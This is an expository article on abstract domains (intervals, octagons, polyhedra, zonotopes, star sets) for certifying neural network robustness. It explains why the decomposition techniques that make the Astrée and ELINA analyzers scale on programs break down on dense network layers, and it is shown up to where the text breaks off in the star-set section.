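# Abstract domains for neural networks: the cost of tracking relations between neurons in wide, dense layers

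## Abstract domains, network layers and a small network to test them on

An abstract domain is a family of shapes, such as boxes or polyhedra, that an analysis program uses to enclose every value a computation can reach. The idea comes from abstract interpretation, a theory introduced by Patrick and Radhia Cousot in 1977, which lets a computer prove facts about all runs of a program without running it. The avionics industry routinely uses abstract interpretation. Astrée, an analyzer for C code, checks for run-time errors such as arithmetic overflows and bad array accesses. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) reports that Astrée can analyze programs of a few million lines and rarely raises a false alarm.

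A neural network is also a program, made up of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps, with weights set by training rather than by a programmer. Since about 2018, several research groups have applied abstract interpretation to networks, usually to prove that no small change to an input, such as slightly brightening a photograph, changes the network's answer.

Some abstract domains bound each variable separately. Relational domains also record how variables constrain one another, which makes an analysis tighter but requires more computation. The extra computation is often manageable for ordinary programs because each statement involves only a few variables, but in a network layer, a single neuron can depend on hundreds or thousands of others.

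### Sound enclosures

Let f be a program or a neural network, X a set of inputs and C a set of acceptable outputs. The task is to prove that f(x) lies in C for every x in X. Testing cannot do this when X is infinite, and it is impractical when X is finite but very large. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, so allowing each pixel only two values gives 2^784 possible images.

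Abstract interpretation replaces X with a shape that contains it. Each operation in f then needs an abstract transformer, a rule that computes an output shape from an input shape. For f(x) = x + 1 and intervals, the rule turns [l, u] into [l + 1, u + 1], so two additions cover infinitely many numbers. To analyze a long computation, the analyzer applies the transformers in the same order as the operations.

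What makes the result a proof is soundness. Write γ(a) for the set of points in a shape a, and f(S) for the set of outputs that f produces from the inputs in S. A transformer f# is sound if, for every shape a in the domain,

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)).

The output shape must contain every point that occurs, though it may also contain points that never do. A chain of sound transformers is sound, so the last shape contains every output that f can produce from X. If that shape lies inside C, the analysis has certified that the property holds for all of X.

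If part of the last shape lies outside C, the analysis is inconclusive. That part may contain real outputs, in which case the property is false, or only points added by the approximation, in which case the property is true and the analysis has raised a false alarm. No fully automatic analyzer can avoid such failures for all programs, because the underlying questions are undecidable. Robustness is decidable for networks with the common ReLU activation, but Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* that the problem is NP-complete, so exact methods can take time exponential in the size of the network. Verifiers for large networks therefore allow some failures in return for speed. After a failure, the user can try a tighter domain, split the input region, or search for a counterexample.

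Soundness also depends on which arithmetic the verifier assumes. Urban and Miné caution that many exact verifiers guarantee their answers only for real arithmetic, while the deployed network computes in floating point and rounds at every step.

### Four domains

The interval domain, also known as Box, bounds each variable x by two numbers, l ≤ x ≤ u. With n variables, the bounds define an n-dimensional box with faces parallel to the axes. No constraint involves more than one variable, so the domain is non-relational.

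Octagons add constraints on pairs of variables. Miné's *The Octagon Abstract Domain* allows every constraint of the form ±x ± y ≤ c, which bounds sums and differences as well as single variables. In two dimensions, these constraints define a shape with at most eight edges, hence the name. Memory use grows with the square of the number of variables, and running time grows with the cube.

A convex polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities a1·x1 + … + an·xn ≤ c, with any coefficients and any number of variables in each. Boxes and octagons are special cases. Polyhedra can express far more than either, but the computation they require in practice grows exponentially with the number of variables.

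Zonotopes work differently: a zonotope is a recipe for producing points. Each variable has a center and a weighted sum of noise symbols,

xi = ci0 + ci1·ε1 + … + cim·εm,

where every noise symbol εj ranges over [−1, 1]. The relations lie in the sharing. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives the pair (1 + ε1, 2 + ε2), whose two coordinates have no symbol in common and fill a square, and the pair (2 + ε1, 2 + ε1), whose coordinates move in lockstep and trace a diagonal line. The range of one variable is easy to read off: the center, plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. Because every symbol can flip its sign, a zonotope is always symmetric about its center, and it cannot fit a lopsided set tightly.

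An example from *AI2*, by Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, shows how the domains differ when they enclose the points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The smallest box is a square from 0 to 2 across and 1 to 3 up, which contains nine points with whole-number coordinates. The paper's zonotope, (1 + ½ε1 + ½ε2, 2 + ½ε1 + ½ε3), cuts off the square's top-left and bottom-right corners, leaving seven of those points. The tightest octagon also cuts off the top-right corner, because none of the original points has coordinates that add up to more than 4, and this leaves six. The tightest polyhedron is the four-sided figure with the original points as its corners, and it contains only one other whole-number point, (1, 2).

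Suppose we apply the function that sends (x, y) to (2x − y, y) and want to prove that the first output is always at least −2. This is true, since the four points give −1, 1, −1 and 2. But over the box, 2x − y can fall to 2·0 − 3 = −3, so interval analysis can't prove it. Over the zonotope, the first output is ½ε1 + ε2 − ½ε3, which proves the property because it is never below −2. The polyhedron includes the constraint y ≤ 2x + 1, which gives the exact minimum, −1.

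### What goes missing with the relations

The smallest case of this loss needs a single variable. Let x lie in [0, 1] and compute x − x. The answer is 0 for every x. Albarghouthi sets this up as a tiny network in which one neuron computes −x and the next adds that to x. An interval analysis puts −x in [−1, 0] and then adds the intervals, lower bound to lower bound and upper to upper:

[0, 1] + [−1, 0] = [−1, 1].

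For two unrelated variables with these ranges, [−1, 1] would be exactly right. Here it is too wide because the intervals don't record that one operand is the negative of the other. A zonotope records this by using the same noise symbol for both. It represents x as ½ + ½ε and −x as −½ − ½ε, so the sum is 0. An octagon records it with constraints. If y stands for −x, then x + y ≤ 0 and −x − y ≤ 0 together force the sum to be 0.

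The same thing happens when one value feeds two neurons. If both outputs equal x, the true set of output pairs is the diagonal of the unit square, but even the tightest intervals give the whole square.

How much precision this loses depends on the computation. In a study of domains on ordinary programs, *Analyzing the Analyzers* (2026) measured a mean precision of 77.2% for octagons. Removing every constraint on a sum of two variables lowered the figure only to 76.6%. Single-variable bounds, which are all that plain intervals track, accounted for most of the gain in precision, and constraints on differences added a little. Intervals are less likely to do this well on a network, because every neuron in a layer typically feeds many neurons in the next, and those then carry overlapping information into the layer after that.

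### Layers, ReLU and local robustness

A fully connected layer takes the m outputs of the previous layer and passes all of them to each of its n neurons. Neuron i computes a weighted sum and adds a constant, its bias:

zi = Wi1·x1 + … + Wim·xm + bi.

Each neuron then applies an activation function, most often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Analyzers commonly treat the weighted sum and the ReLU as two separate assignments, each with its own variable. A layer's width is the number of neurons in it, and the network's depth is the number of layers.

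In a convolutional layer, each neuron takes its inputs from only one patch of the image. The layer slides a small filter across the image and uses the same weights to compute one weighted sum at each position. Gehr and colleagues work through a 2×2 filter on a 4×4 image, which yields a 3×3 output. Written as a matrix, that layer has nine rows and sixteen columns, with at most four nonzero entries in each row. An analyzer can therefore treat it as a fully connected layer in which most weights are zero. A filter extends through all the channels of its input, so even a small patch can contain many values. In the network that Gehr and colleagues trained on small color photographs, the fourth convolutional layer has 3×3 filters over 32 channels, so each of its neurons depends on 288 values.

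Zonotopes and polyhedra can represent weighted sums exactly because the sums are linear, but they can lose precision at a ReLU. Suppose an analysis has computed the range [l, u] for a ReLU's input. If u ≤ 0, the output is always 0. If l ≥ 0, the output always equals the input. Both cases are linear, so these two domains lose no precision. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, meaning that the bend in the ReLU's graph falls inside the range and one straight line cannot describe the output. The analysis then has to enclose the graph in a convex shape, called a relaxation, which includes input-output pairs that the real function never produces. An exact method can instead treat the two sides of the bend as separate cases, but k unstable neurons give up to 2^k combinations.

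Whether a neuron is unstable depends on the analysis as well as the network. A looser domain computes wider ranges, which contain zero more often, so more neurons are unstable and each one adds another relaxation.

Researchers most often try to certify local robustness. A classifier's answer is the label whose output neuron has the largest value. Given an input c with label k, local robustness requires that every input in some neighborhood of c also receives label k. The usual neighborhood lets each pixel change independently by at most some amount δ, so that |xi − ci| ≤ δ for every i. This set is a box, and all four domains represent it exactly. To prove local robustness, the analysis computes a lower bound on yk − yj for every other label j and checks that all these bounds are positive. The proof applies only to inputs in the chosen neighborhood of c.

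### Two variables or a thousand

*Tutorial on Static Inference of Numeric Invariants by Abstract Interpretation* (Miné, 2017) uses a short C function to show why an analysis of ordinary code tracks relations between variables. The function finds the remainder R of A divided by B by repeated subtraction, executing R = R − B and Q = Q + 1 as long as R ≥ B. R never becomes negative, but an analysis that tracks only the signs of variables cannot prove this, since a nonnegative number minus a nonnegative number can have either sign. An analysis with linear inequalities records R ≥ B on entry to the loop and concludes that R − B ≥ 0.

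One relation between two variables was enough in this example, and no statement in the loop reads more than two variables. Much code is like this, and analyzers take advantage of it. The programs that Astrée analyzes have far too many variables to put in one octagon. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* describes how Astrée divides the variables into small packs and uses a separate octagon for some of these packs. The computation for each octagon depends on the size of its pack, not the size of the program.

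By contrast, a neuron in a fully connected layer that follows a layer of 1,000 neurons has an assignment with 1,000 variables, each with its own weight. If the layer also has 1,000 neurons, it performs 1,000 such assignments on the same variables and uses a million weights. Every output depends on every input, so any two outputs are related through all the inputs they share, and there is no obvious way to form packs. Octagons also help little because an octagon constraint holds at most two variables, with coefficients of 1 or −1, while a trained neuron computes a sum of 1,000 weighted terms, such as 0.031·x1 − 1.2·x2 + 0.7·x3 + …. In their 2025 monograph, Singh and colleagues judge that octagons are as imprecise as boxes on such assignments and require more computation.

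Networks are easier to analyze than programs in one respect. They typically have no loops, so an analyzer can go through the layers once, from input to output, without having to work out what holds after an unknown number of repetitions.

### The running network

A network with two inputs is small enough to analyze by hand in every domain. Singh and colleagues used this one in 2019 to demonstrate DeepPoly, the analyzer that their paper introduced. Its weights are all 1, −1 or 0, and with a separate variable for each ReLU it amounts to ten assignments:

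| Step | Assignments |
|---|---|
| First weighted sums | x3 = x1 + x2, x4 = x1 − x2 |
| ReLU | x5 = max(0, x3), x6 = max(0, x4) |
| Second weighted sums | x7 = x5 + x6, x8 = x5 − x6 |
| ReLU | x9 = max(0, x7), x10 = max(0, x8) |
| Outputs | x11 = x9 + x10 + 1, x12 = x10 |

The inputs x1 and x2 stand for an image of two pixels, each anywhere in [−1, 1]. The property to prove is x11 > x12 for all such images, which means that the network gives every one of them the same label. Four sample inputs show how the values move:

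| (x1, x2) | x3 | x4 | x5 | x6 | x7 | x8 | x11 | x12 | x11 − x12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both x3 and x4 range over [−2, 2], so the two ReLUs in the first hidden layer are unstable in any sound analysis. The ReLU on x8 is also unstable in any sound analysis. The ReLU on x7 changes nothing, because x7 is the sum of two nonnegative numbers, but an analysis benefits from this only if the lower bound it computes for x7 is at least 0.

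The true range of x7 is [0, 2]. When x3 and x4 are both positive, x2 cancels and x7 = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which is at most 2. When only one of them is positive, x7 equals that one, which is also at most 2. When neither is positive, x7 is 0. The variables x5 and x6 can each reach 2, but never together, because x5 is 2 only at (1, 1), where x6 is 0, and x6 is 2 only at (1, −1), where x5 is 0. A tight bound on x7 therefore requires tracking how x5 and x6 depend on the same two inputs.

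Both outputs contain x10, which cancels in the difference, so x11 − x12 = x9 + 1 = x7 + 1. The difference is at least 1, with equality at points such as (−1, 0), so the property holds. The analysis has to bound this difference directly, because even the exact ranges of the two outputs overlap. Over the whole input region, x11 takes values from 1 to 5 and x12 takes values from 0 to 2.

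## Convex polyhedra on programs: savings from sparse dependencies

Cousot and Halbwachs (1978) introduced convex polyhedra as an abstract domain in *Automatic discovery of linear restraints among variables of a program*. The domain's exponential worst-case complexity gave it a reputation for being impractical on large programs. In *Fast polyhedra abstract domain*, Singh, Püschel and Vechev (2017) nevertheless used it to analyze Linux device drivers of more than 50,000 lines, in many cases within seconds and without losing precision. Their method relies on each statement involving only a few variables, so that most pairs of variables share no constraint.

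### Inequalities and vertices

The two standard descriptions of a polyhedron are a list of inequalities and a list of generators. The generators are its vertices (corners) and, if it is unbounded, its rays (directions in which it extends to infinity). The unit square has four inequalities and four vertices. The region where x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0 has two inequalities, one vertex at the origin, and two rays, one along each axis.

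Some operations take little computation when a polyhedron is stored as a list of inequalities. When a program enters a branch guarded by a test such as x + y ≤ 4, the analyzer adds that inequality to the list. To intersect two polyhedra, it combines their lists. If it had only the vertices, it would have to find every point where a new boundary cuts an edge of the old polyhedron.

Other operations take little computation on generators. For a linear assignment, the analyzer applies the assignment to each generator. At the end of an if statement, where two branches meet, the join operation returns one polyhedron that contains the results of both. The tightest polyhedron it can return is the convex hull of the two. Given both lists of generators, the analyzer pools them and discards the points that are no longer corners.

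In *The Two Variable Per Inequality Abstract Domain*, Simon, King and Howe (2010) illustrate the join with two rectangles. In both, x1 lies between 1 and 7, while x2 lies between 2 and 8 in the first and between 10 and 16 in the second. Pooling their corners gives eight points. Four are the corners of the convex hull, a taller rectangle with x2 between 2 and 16, and the other four lie on its sides. The join is sound but not exact, because it includes the strip where x2 is between 8 and 10, which neither branch reaches.

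If we add a third variable that lies between 0 and 3 in both branches, each rectangle becomes a box with six inequalities and eight vertices. With d variables, a box has 2d inequalities and 2^d vertices, so 20 variables give 40 inequalities and 1,048,576 vertices. The two input boxes and the box that results from the join all have short descriptions, but the method has to list over a million vertices for each input. Keeping only vertices would not solve the problem, because some shapes have the opposite proportions, such as the set where |x1| + … + |xd| ≤ 1, which has 2d vertices and 2^d inequalities.

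Standard implementations therefore keep both descriptions, run each operation on the one that suits it, then convert the result to update the other. Singh, Püschel and Vechev (2018), in *A Practical Construction for Decomposing Numerical Abstract Domains*, list the running times for n variables, m inequalities and g generators. Adding a test takes time proportional to n, an intersection to nm, and an assignment or a join to ng. Conversion in either direction is the slowest step, taking time exponential in n and g. It is also hard to avoid, because ordinary code alternates between tests, which need inequalities, and joins, which need generators.

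### Small octagons in Astrée

The developers of Astrée chose octagons over polyhedra, partly because polyhedra need more time and memory and partly because the polyhedra domain did not support floating-point arithmetic at the time. An analyzer can run every octagon operation on the constraints alone, without listing vertices. But memory use grows quadratically with the number of variables, which rules out a single octagon for a whole program. An octagon over n variables has up to 2n² bounds, two for each variable and four for each pair. Astrée's main test program in 2003 had about 10,000 global and static variables, so a single octagon would have had 200 million bounds. At eight bytes each, they would have filled 1.6 gigabytes, and the test computer had one gigabyte of memory. Closure, the step that derives every implied bound, takes cubic time, so each closure would take on the order of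 a trillion steps for this program.

Most of the 200 million bounds are usually present, so skipping absent ones saves little work. *Why does ASTRÉE scale up?* (Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, 2009) explains that almost any two variables have a bound on their sum and difference, whether or not the program relates them. For example, if x ≤ 3 and y ≤ 5, then x + y ≤ 8. Most such bounds are redundant, but removing them takes cubic time too.

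Astrée chooses its packs of variables before the analysis starts. It creates one pack for each stretch of source code between a pair of curly braces, and puts into it every variable that occurs there in a linear assignment or test, ignoring more deeply nested code. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* gives an example of code that needs such relations:

R = X − Z; L = X; if (R > V) L = Z + V;

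At the end, L is never greater than X, because the last assignment runs only if X − Z > V, which means that Z + V < X. This inequality has three variables, so an octagon cannot express it. Astrée instead takes the range [c, d] it has computed for V and records c ≤ L − Z ≤ d, which is enough to prove that later operations on L do not overflow.

The main test program had 75,000 lines after preprocessing, and Astrée found 2,600 packs in it, averaging four variables each. An octagon over four variables has at most 32 bounds. If every pack had exactly four variables, the octagons would have at most about 83,000 bounds in total, compared with 200 million for the single large one. Bigger packs that spanned several levels of nesting did not make the analysis of these programs more precise.

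Even so, only 400 of the 2,600 packs improved the result. Astrée lists the useful packs, so the next run can leave out the others. This is safe because removing an octagon only removes information. On the largest program, leaving out the other packs cut the running time from 1 hour 40 minutes to 40 minutes and memory use from 550 to 150 megabytes. The developers would run a full analysis at night and use its list of useful packs the next day.

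By 2009 Astrée could analyze programs of up to a million lines. Cousot and colleagues found that the number of packs grew in proportion to the length of the code, while their size stayed constant and no variable appeared in more than three packs. The octagon analysis therefore scaled linearly with program size. This scaling depends on a limit in the packing procedure, which follows chains of dependencies from one variable to the next only as far as the enclosing braces. The control programs that Astrée analyzes run in one big loop that interrelates nearly all their variables, so without this limit the chains could put every variable into the same pack.

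### What static packs lose

Astrée records no relation between two variables that never share a pack. Suppose that one pack contains x and y, with x ≤ y, and another contains y and z, with y ≤ z. Together they imply x ≤ z, but neither pack's octagon includes both x and z. If the program then sets y to 0, the analyzer has to discard both inequalities, because they describe y's old value. An octagon over all three variables would have kept x ≤ z, but with two packs the analyzer can no longer derive it.

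The Astrée team could accept such losses because it worked on one family of programs and checked the results. The packs and several other refinements reduced false alarms on the main program from 1,200 to 11. The developers had to adapt the packing strategy only when the tool that generated the programs changed substantially. On unfamiliar code, there is no such assurance that the packs contain the right variables.

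Restricting constraints to octagons also loses some relations. If an integer takes up four bytes, element i of an array starts at byte b = 4i, and an octagon cannot express this relation because of the coefficient 4. Simon and colleagues cite this as a case where Astrée needs an additional domain. Their domain allows any coefficients but at most two variables per inequality, so a join needs only a two-dimensional convex hull for each pair of variables, which a fast algorithm can compute. Relations among three or more variables still require polyhedra.

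### Blocks that change during the analysis

ELINA, a library of numerical domains developed at ETH Zurich, keeps general polyhedra but divides the variables into blocks, with constraints only between variables in the same block. It updates the blocks as it processes each statement instead of fixing them in advance. Nicolas Halbwachs and colleagues tried to decompose polyhedra in this way in 2003, but the blocks they used were too coarse, according to Singh and colleagues.

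An example with four variables shows what the blocks save. Suppose the analyzer has reached a point in the program where these constraints hold:

- 0 ≤ x1, x1 ≤ x2 and x2 ≤ 5
- 0 ≤ x3 ≤ 3, 0 ≤ x4 ≤ 3 and x3 + x4 ≤ 5

No constraint connects the first line to the second, so the blocks are {x1, x2} and {x3, x4}. The constraints on the first block define a triangle with vertices (0, 0), (0, 5) and (5, 5). Those on the second define a pentagon with vertices (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 2), (2, 3) and (0, 3).

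If the analyzer treats all four variables as one polyhedron, each vertex combines a corner of the triangle with a corner of the pentagon. This gives 3 × 5 = 15 vertices with four coordinates each, or 60 numbers. Separate blocks need only 3 + 5 = 8 vertices with two coordinates each, or 16 numbers. The number of inequalities is eight in both cases. The difference in vertices grows quickly with the number of blocks. Ten pentagons over 20 variables have 50 vertices when stored separately and 5^10 = 9,765,625 when combined.

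For each test or assignment, ELINA finds the blocks that contain the variables in the statement, merges them, and runs the ordinary polyhedra operation on the merged block. It copies the other blocks unchanged. In the example, the test x3 + x4 ≤ 4 cuts a corner off the pentagon and leaves the triangle unchanged. The test x2 + x3 ≤ 6 involves both blocks, so ELINA has to merge them and work on the four-dimensional shape with its 15 vertices.

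An assignment can also separate variables. Suppose the program executes x2 = x4. The analyzer first merges the two blocks, because the statement mentions a variable from each. But the assignment overwrites the old value of x2, which was the only link between x1 and the other variables. The analyzer can therefore split the merged block into {x1}, with 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 5, and {x2, x3, x4}, with x2 = x4 added to the constraints on x3 and x4. Such splitting was one of the improvements in the 2018 version.

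Joins are harder, because the convex hull can relate variables that were independent in both branches. Suppose one branch sets x1 and x3 to 0 and the other sets both to 1. Within each branch, both variables are constants and each has its own block. The convex hull of (0, 0) and (1, 1) is the line segment between them, on which x1 = x3. To find this relation, the analyzer must compute the hull for both variables together. ELINA first merges blocks where necessary to give both branches the same partition. It then compares the branches block by block, copies the blocks that are equal, and merges the rest into one block before taking the hull. If the branches change many variables in different ways, a single join can produce a large block.

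The analyzer keeps a partition that may be coarser than necessary, because finding the finest one after every statement could take as long as the operation itself. A block that is too large only slows the analysis, whereas separating two variables that share a constraint would lose that constraint. Astrée's packs, by contrast, are fixed before the analysis. Singh and colleagues note that a fixed partition often separates variables that become related later, and that blocks that change during the analysis are often smaller as well. They prove that, with the standard polyhedra operations, the version with changing blocks describes the same set of points as the version without blocks.

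When the variables are split into blocks, the computation needed for conversion grows exponentially with the size of each block. The total is the sum over the blocks, so the largest block usually accounts for most of it.

### Drivers and control-flow programs

To measure the savings, Singh and colleagues compared their new version of ELINA with the 2017 version and with the Parma Polyhedra Library (PPL), which treats all variables as one polyhedron. They analyzed programs from two categories of an annual software verification competition, Linux device drivers and control-flow programs. Every analysis ran on the same desktop computer with 16 gigabytes of memory and had a four-hour limit.

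The detailed results cover 13 large programs. PPL ran out of memory on six and reached the time limit on two more. The new version of ELINA finished all 13, twelve in under half a minute. In the table, "largest block" means the largest block after each join, and the speedups were calculated from unrounded times.

| Program | Most variables | Largest block, maximum | Largest block, average | PPL | New ELINA | Speedup |
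|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| firewire_firedtv | 159 | 40 | 4 | 331 s | 0.2 s | 1,527 |
| net_fddi_skfp | 589 | 45 | 9 | 6,142 s | 4.4 s | 1,386 |
| usb_core_main0 | 365 | 60 | 11 | 4,003 s | 29 s | 136 |
| p10_l00 | 303 | 79 | 16 | 121 s | 5.4 s | 22.4 |
| net_ppp | 218 | 51 | 28 | 10,530 s | 891 s | 11.8 |
| staging_vt6656 | 675 | 25 | 4 | over 4 hours | 0.5 s | over 28,800 |
| p13_l53 | 1,631 | 26 | 10 | out of memory | 25 s | n/a |

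The control-flow program p13_l53 has up to 1,631 variables at once, more than any of the others, but none of its blocks has more than 26. PPL used all 16 gigabytes of memory analyzing it, while the new ELINA needed 0.9 gigabytes.

The experiment included only programs on which PPL ran for at least two minutes, so the speedups are probably larger than they would be on a typical program. The analyzer also treated each function separately, while Astrée follows calls through the whole program. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether blocks would stay this small in a program with 10,000 global variables and one loop that connects nearly all of them.

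The blocks sometimes made the analysis more precise, although the method aims only to preserve precision. All three libraries store coefficients as 64-bit integers, and when a coefficient grows too large, they discard every constraint at that point in the program. On the 13 programs, this happened 58 times with PPL and 21 times with the new ELINA.

Octagons gained less from blocks than polyhedra did, with speedups of up to 40 times, because their complexity is cubic rather than exponential. Blocks can even make polyhedra faster than octagons, which are usually the faster domain. On p13_l53, polyhedra with blocks took 25 seconds and octagons without blocks took 43. On another driver, mtd_ubi, both domains used blocks, and the octagon analysis took 532 seconds while the polyhedra analysis took 1.9. The octagon analysis was slower there because widening, the operation that forces the analysis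 of a loop to settle on a result, took longer to converge.

### Dense dependencies in net_ppp

The driver net_ppp has fewer variables than most of the other programs, yet the new ELINA took 891 seconds to analyze it, about thirty times as long as the next slowest. Its speedup over PPL was only 11.8, the smallest in the experiment, because its variables depend closely on one another. After a join, net_ppp has an average of 58 variables, and its largest block contains about half of them, 28 on average. In p13_l53, the largest block contains an average of 10 variables out of 342.

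Most of the variables that ELINA groups into one block in net_ppp do have constraints in common, so even the finest exact decomposition has to keep them together. Singh and colleagues computed the finest possible partition after each join, and its largest block still had 20 variables on average in net_ppp, compared with between 3 and 9 in the other twelve programs.

The same pattern appears in the other four programs that PPL finished analyzing. As the average size of the largest block rises from 4 to 9, 11, 16 and 28, the speedup falls from 1,527 to 1,386, 136, 22.4 and 11.8. The total number of variables does not predict the speedup, since the program with the fewest variables has the largest speedup and the one with the next fewest has the smallest. Five programs are too few to establish a formula, but the result is consistent with the computation needed for conversion, which grows exponentially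 with block size. Even in net_ppp, the dependencies build up over many statements, while the first neuron in a fully connected layer links all its inputs at once.

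## Convex polyhedra on networks: what a dense layer does to the savings

Suppose that each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image can vary independently within a small range. ELINA would start with 784 blocks, one per pixel, each an interval with two inequalities and two vertices. The first neuron of a fully connected layer then computes

z1 = W1,1·x1 + … + W1,784·x784 + b1.

Trained weights are hardly ever exactly zero, so ELINA has to merge all 784 blocks for this one assignment, and decomposition no longer saves anything.

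### The cost of the first neuron

As separate blocks, the pixels need 784 pairs of endpoints, or 1,568 numbers. As a single block, they form a 784-dimensional box, which still has only 1,568 inequalities but has 2^784 vertices, or about 10^236. In net_ppp, the driver that took ELINA longest, the largest block had 28 variables on average.

The analyzer can't split this block again, because the equation for z1 contains every pixel. It could discard the pixels after finishing the layer, since the next layer uses only the neurons. But the neurons all depend on the same pixels, so in general they form one block too. Even if they didn't, the first neuron of the next layer would merge them.

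Convolutional layers only delay the merging. A 3×3 filter on a 28×28 image first merges nine pixels into one block. One step to the right, it covers six of the same pixels and three new ones, so the block grows to twelve pixels. The filter has 26 × 26 = 676 positions, and by the last one the overlaps have linked all 784 pixels.

### Splits and joins in a ReLU layer

AI2, the analyzer that Gehr and colleagues built in 2018, can run on several domains, including polyhedra. It processes a ReLU layer one neuron at a time. For neuron zi, it splits the current polyhedron into the part where zi ≥ 0, which it leaves unchanged, and the part where zi < 0, in which it sets zi to 0. It then joins the two parts, which requires computing a convex hull if the neuron is unstable. If the neuron is stable, one part is empty and no join is needed.

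Each split and join forces the analyzer to convert between inequalities and vertices, as tests and joins in a program do. A layer with 20 unstable neurons needs 20 splits and 20 convex hulls in sequence, all on a polyhedron that spans the whole layer. A split can also add vertices, one wherever the boundary zi = 0 crosses an edge.

The running network is small enough for this to work well. The possible pairs (x3, x4) form a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). For the ReLU on x3, the analyzer keeps the right half, a triangle, and flattens the left half onto the line segment from (0, −2) to (0, 2). That segment is already an edge of the triangle, so taking the convex hull adds no points. The ReLU on x4 works the same way and leaves a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2).

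Every point of this triangle satisfies x5 + x6 ≤ 2, so the analysis gives the true range of x7, [0, 2]. In the second hidden layer, the pairs (x7, x8) form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 2) and (2, −2). The ReLU on x8 turns it into a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 2). The exact range of the difference x11 − x12 = x9 + 1 is therefore [1, 3], and the property holds.

Polyhedra are not always this precise. Let x lie in [−1, 1], and let two neurons compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). At least one of them is always 0, so the possible pairs lie on two line segments that meet at the origin. Their convex hull is a triangle, which includes impossible pairs such as (½, ½).

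The larger problem is running time. Gehr and colleagues reported no verification results for polyhedra because the analysis took several days on their smallest networks. Their two smallest fully connected architectures had three and six layers of 20 neurons, or 60 and 120 in total. With its other domains, AI2 took minutes at most on networks with up to 1,800 neurons.

The input regions in these tests were also easier than a box in which all 784 pixels vary. Gehr and colleagues allowed only pixels that were already bright to become brighter. In one image of an 8, with the largest brightness change they tested, 84 pixels could vary. The resulting box still has 2^84 vertices, about 2 × 10^25. Smaller changes let fewer pixels vary, so some regions had fewer vertices.

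### Two lower bounds per ReLU

An analyzer could try to avoid vertices by working only with inequalities, but their number can grow exponentially too. For an unstable neuron with input z in [l, u] and output y, the tightest convex relaxation is a triangle with three inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

The first two are lower bounds on y. Neither implies the other, so the analyzer has to try both when it substitutes for y in a later expression.

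In the running network, x5 is at least 0 and at least x3, and x6 is at least 0 and at least x4. Since x7 = x5 + x6, there are four combinations:

- x7 ≥ 0
- x7 ≥ x3 = x1 + x2
- x7 ≥ x4 = x1 − x2
- x7 ≥ x3 + x4 = 2·x1

None of the four is redundant. The first gives the highest bound at (x1, x2) = (−1, 0), the second at (0, 1), the third at (0, −1), and the fourth at (1, 0). Together they determine x7 exactly, because max(0, x3) + max(0, x4) always equals the largest of the four right-hand sides.

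With more neurons, each substitution can double the list of bounds. Singh and colleagues count up to 2^p lower bounds and 2^n upper bounds for a weighted sum with p positive and n negative weights. Negative weights affect the upper bounds because they reverse the inequalities. A neuron with 1,000 unstable inputs, 500 with positive weights and 500 with negative, can have 2^500 (about 3 × 10^150) lower bounds and as many upper bounds. The next layer then combines these lists. DeepPoly avoids this growth by keeping only one lower bound per neuron.

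### Octagons on a layer

Octagons are the obvious fallback, since the number of octagon constraints grows only with the square of the number of variables. AI2's largest convolutional network has about 53,000 neurons. A single octagon over all of them would have 2 × 53,000² bounds, about 5.6 billion, which take up 45 gigabytes at eight bytes each. These would fit in the 512 gigabytes of memory on the server that ran AI2, but each closure takes time cubic in the number of neurons, or around 10^14 steps.

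Analyzing one layer at a time would take less memory. The widest layer in that network applies 24 filters at 30 × 30 positions, so it has 21,600 neurons, and its octagon would have about 0.93 billion bounds, which take up 7.5 gigabytes. A fully connected layer of 1,000 neurons needs only 2 million bounds. The main obstacle on such layers is that an octagon cannot express a weighted sum of many neurons.

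A wider version of the running network's first layer shows how much this loses. Let n inputs range over [−1, 1], and let two neurons compute

z1 = x1 + (x2 + … + xn) and z2 = x1 − (x2 + … + xn).

The sum z1 + z2 equals 2·x1, so it never exceeds 2. An octagon cannot store either equation, but it can store z1 − x2 ≤ n − 1 and z2 + x2 ≤ n − 1. Adding these gives z1 + z2 ≤ 2n − 2. With two inputs, as in the running network, this bound is exactly 2. With 1,000 inputs it is 1,998, while plain intervals give 2,000. Each octagon constraint links a neuron to only one of its inputs and must allow for the worst values of the other 999.

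### Star sets

The list of bounds on x7 grew because the analyzer eliminated x5 and x6. If it keeps a variable for each ReLU output, it needs only three inequalities per unstable neuron. It can then find a neuron's range by linear programming instead of elimination. Linear programming finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, in time polynomial in the size of the problem and without listing vertices.

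Star sets are polyhedra in a form that suits this approach. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, define a star set by an anchor c, generators v1, …, vm and a list of inequalities on the coefficients α1, …, αm:

x = c + α1·v1 + … + αm·vm, where Pα ≤ q.

If the inequalities only confine each coefficient to [−1, 1], the star set is a zonotope. With further inequalities, a star set can represent any bounded polyhedron.

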